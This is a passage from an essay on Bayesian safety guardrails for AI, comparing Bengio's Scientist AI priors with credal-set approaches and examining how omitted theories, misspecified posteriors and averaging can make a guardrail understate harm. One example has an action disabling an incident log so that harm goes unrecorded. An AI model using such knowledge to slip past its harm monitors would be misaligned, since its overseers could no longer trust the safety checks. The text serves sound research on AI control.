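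The credal set is correct in every row but nearly useless. At any limit below 50%, it rules out this repair and every other one the engineers understand as poorly, and without repairs the grid will eventually fail too.

A Bayesian would add the missing theory, that the backup line is faulty. Suppose it gets a prior weight of 1/1000 and the designer accepts a δ of 5%, so that α is just under 0.00005. The new theory is in the kept set from the start, so the bound is immediately 30%, which is correct. After nine repairs without a blackout, the theory's weight drops below α and the bound returns to 2%. If the line were faulty, nine safe repairs would have a probability of 0.7⁹, or 4%, within the accepted 5%.

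So the larger prior gives a bound that holds at the beginning and then tightens, which the fixed interval can't do. But the guardrail would refuse those nine repairs, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as repairs that human engineers choose to make. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour to the agent.

### Why more data may not help

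Berk proved in 1966 that when the data are independent and the true theory is missing from the prior, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result carries over in this form. But a theory can be closest overall and still be badly wrong about harm, because harm is rare and contributes little to the divergence.

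Suppose demand is high on half of all nights and, independently of demand, there is a 2% chance of a blackout each night. Theory A is right about demand but puts the chance of a blackout at 0.1%. Theory B is right about blackouts but expects high demand on only 30% of nights. The divergence from the truth is 0.041 per night for A and 0.087 for B. The posterior therefore settles on A, whose harm estimate is one-twentieth of the true value.

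At first both theories are plausible, and the worst-case bound of 2% is correct. After more data eliminate B, both guardrails use 0.1%, which is too low. The truth combines the correct halves of the two theories, so a designer could easily add it, but only after noticing that it was missing.

The posterior may also never converge, as with the left lever that pays exactly half the time. The 2024 paper gives a similar example. If only one of the two competing theories predicts harm, that theory will repeatedly leave and rejoin the kept set.

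### How Scientist AI answers the objection

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and twelve colleagues, describes the full design, called *Scientist AI*. A world model generates theories that explain the data, expressed as statements about what causes what. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. The system keeps no memory between questions, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, which should leave it without goals. It also distinguishes "someone wrote that the line is sound", which it observes, from "the line is sound", which it has to infer.

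The main defence against a missing truth is to put no limit on how long a theory can be. The prior favours shorter theories, as Solomonoff's does, but it excludes none that the language can express. Bengio gave the same answer in 2023 when a listener asked how to make sure the prior didn't rule out the dangerous possibilities.

The neural network that proposes theories can overlook good ones, even if they belong to the class. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the problem to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. It again proposes including all existing scientific theories, but this only ensures that the system doesn't neglect ideas people have already had.

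Limited computing power also steers the AI away from the most accurate theories. The equations of quantum physics describe molecules very accurately, but working out what they imply for a large molecule is infeasible. The 2025 paper predicts that the AI's approximate posterior will favour chemistry in such cases, and biology for still larger systems, because these theories take less computation to evaluate. So a working Scientist AI would rely on theories that are false in detail and valid only within certain domains. The paper also leaves open whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about the choice of theories, citing a textbook on imprecise probabilities.

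*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest formal safety argument from LawZero, Bengio's institute. Realizability is now a numbered requirement, which means at least one correct causal model of the world must be in the class. Bengio and colleagues defend this by arguing that the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, so by the Church–Turing thesis they can express every known scientific model. The paper also requires the same causal laws to govern the future as the past.

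Scientist AI's design removes one of the difficulties Kosoy and Appel describe. When asked what would follow from a certain answer, the model treats that answer as fixed from outside, so it doesn't have to simulate the computation that produced it. It still has to account for the people and other AI systems that react to the answer.

The 2026 guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set limit. With a limit of 1, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.29%, because the log odds rise by 1.07. It allows an answer that raises the chance from 30% to 50%, because the log odds rise by only 0.85. The designers would therefore need a separate limit for situations that are already dangerous.

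This guardrail also averages over the posterior instead of using the worst plausible theory. If the correct theory is the only one that predicts a disaster, the average can understate the danger, as Bengio warned in 2023. The 2025 design was more cautious because it would also reject an action that is dangerous under any sufficiently plausible reading of the safety rules.

The main 2026 theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, at the start of training, of any group with about the same training loss. The second is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For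 example, a predictor that let a chatbot cause severe mental illness in 100 users might have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

An omitted theory is enough to produce coordinated errors. If no theory in the posterior recognises that a certain way of talking harms people, all 10,000 judgements are wrong for the same reason. The theorem doesn't count such a predictor as dangerous, because it measures danger by the posterior and not by the truth. The paper states that whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". It also has to assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment,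 since many small accepted risks can add up to a large one.

### What a larger prior fixes and what needs a wider set

A larger prior removes errors that come from leaving out a theory that a person or machine could have written down and evaluated. Adding a theory does little harm to the mixture's predictions, since giving it a weight of 1/1000 raises total log loss by at most about 0.001 nats. A machine could also try millions of theories, including ones that no person would think of, whereas a hand-written credal set is only as wide as its authors chose to make it. The 50% in the repair example was a guess, and it would have failed if the true figure had been 60%. The Bayesian approach also assigns probabilities to the possibilities, so it can allow useful actions that a wide interval would rule out. The case for this approach gets stronger if AI systems become very good at generating theories,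 as they recently have at mathematics.

The strongest case for a wider set comes from processes that nobody can model exactly, however many theories are on the list. People may change their electricity use in response to the guardrail's own decisions, and a rival AI system may be as complex as the one modelling it. A program that describes such a process may exist, and a prior over all programs gives it some weight, but that doesn't help a system that can't find or run the program. In the earlier grid example, a range of 0.1 to 0.4 for the chance of high demand covers any behaviour that keeps the chance within those limits, without a theory of that behaviour. An approximate theory is also safer when stated as a range, because a reaction that doesn't release exactly 100 units of heat may still release between 80 and 120.

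Some errors come from averaging over theories rather than from the choice of theories. Suppose the system learns about harm from an incident log. One theory defines harm as what happened and another as what the log records. As long as the log is accurate, no data can distinguish them, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. If an action would disable the log, it may be harmful under the first theory and harmless under the second, and the average then depends on an arbitrary choice of prior. Taking the worst case over both theories blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues discuss this example, and their 2024 rule handles it well as long as nobody has yet tampered with the log and α is small enough to keep both theories.

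The two approaches may be closer than their assumptions suggest. In their list of open problems, Bengio's group propose looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, because a full theory of the world is too large to work with. They add that this could remove the need for positive prior weight on a single correct model of everything. A partial explanation that constrains the chance of a blackout but does not constrain demand is an incomplete model in Kosoy's 2017 sense. Theories A and B above would then cause no problem, because a hypothesis that only caps blackouts at 2% of nights is true whatever demand does. A Bayesian could get the same protection by forecasting only blackouts, but would have to decide in advance to forecast those.

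Kosoy's forecaster and the betting market in Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper already learn from hypotheses of this kind. Their guarantees concern forecasts and regret, but a guardrail needs a bound on the probability of a particular harm. A combined theorem would assume that some true partial theory has positive prior weight, instead of assuming that the true theory does. Its harm bound would be useful only if at least one of those true partial theories put a low upper limit on the probability of that harm, and a person or machine would still have to find that theory.
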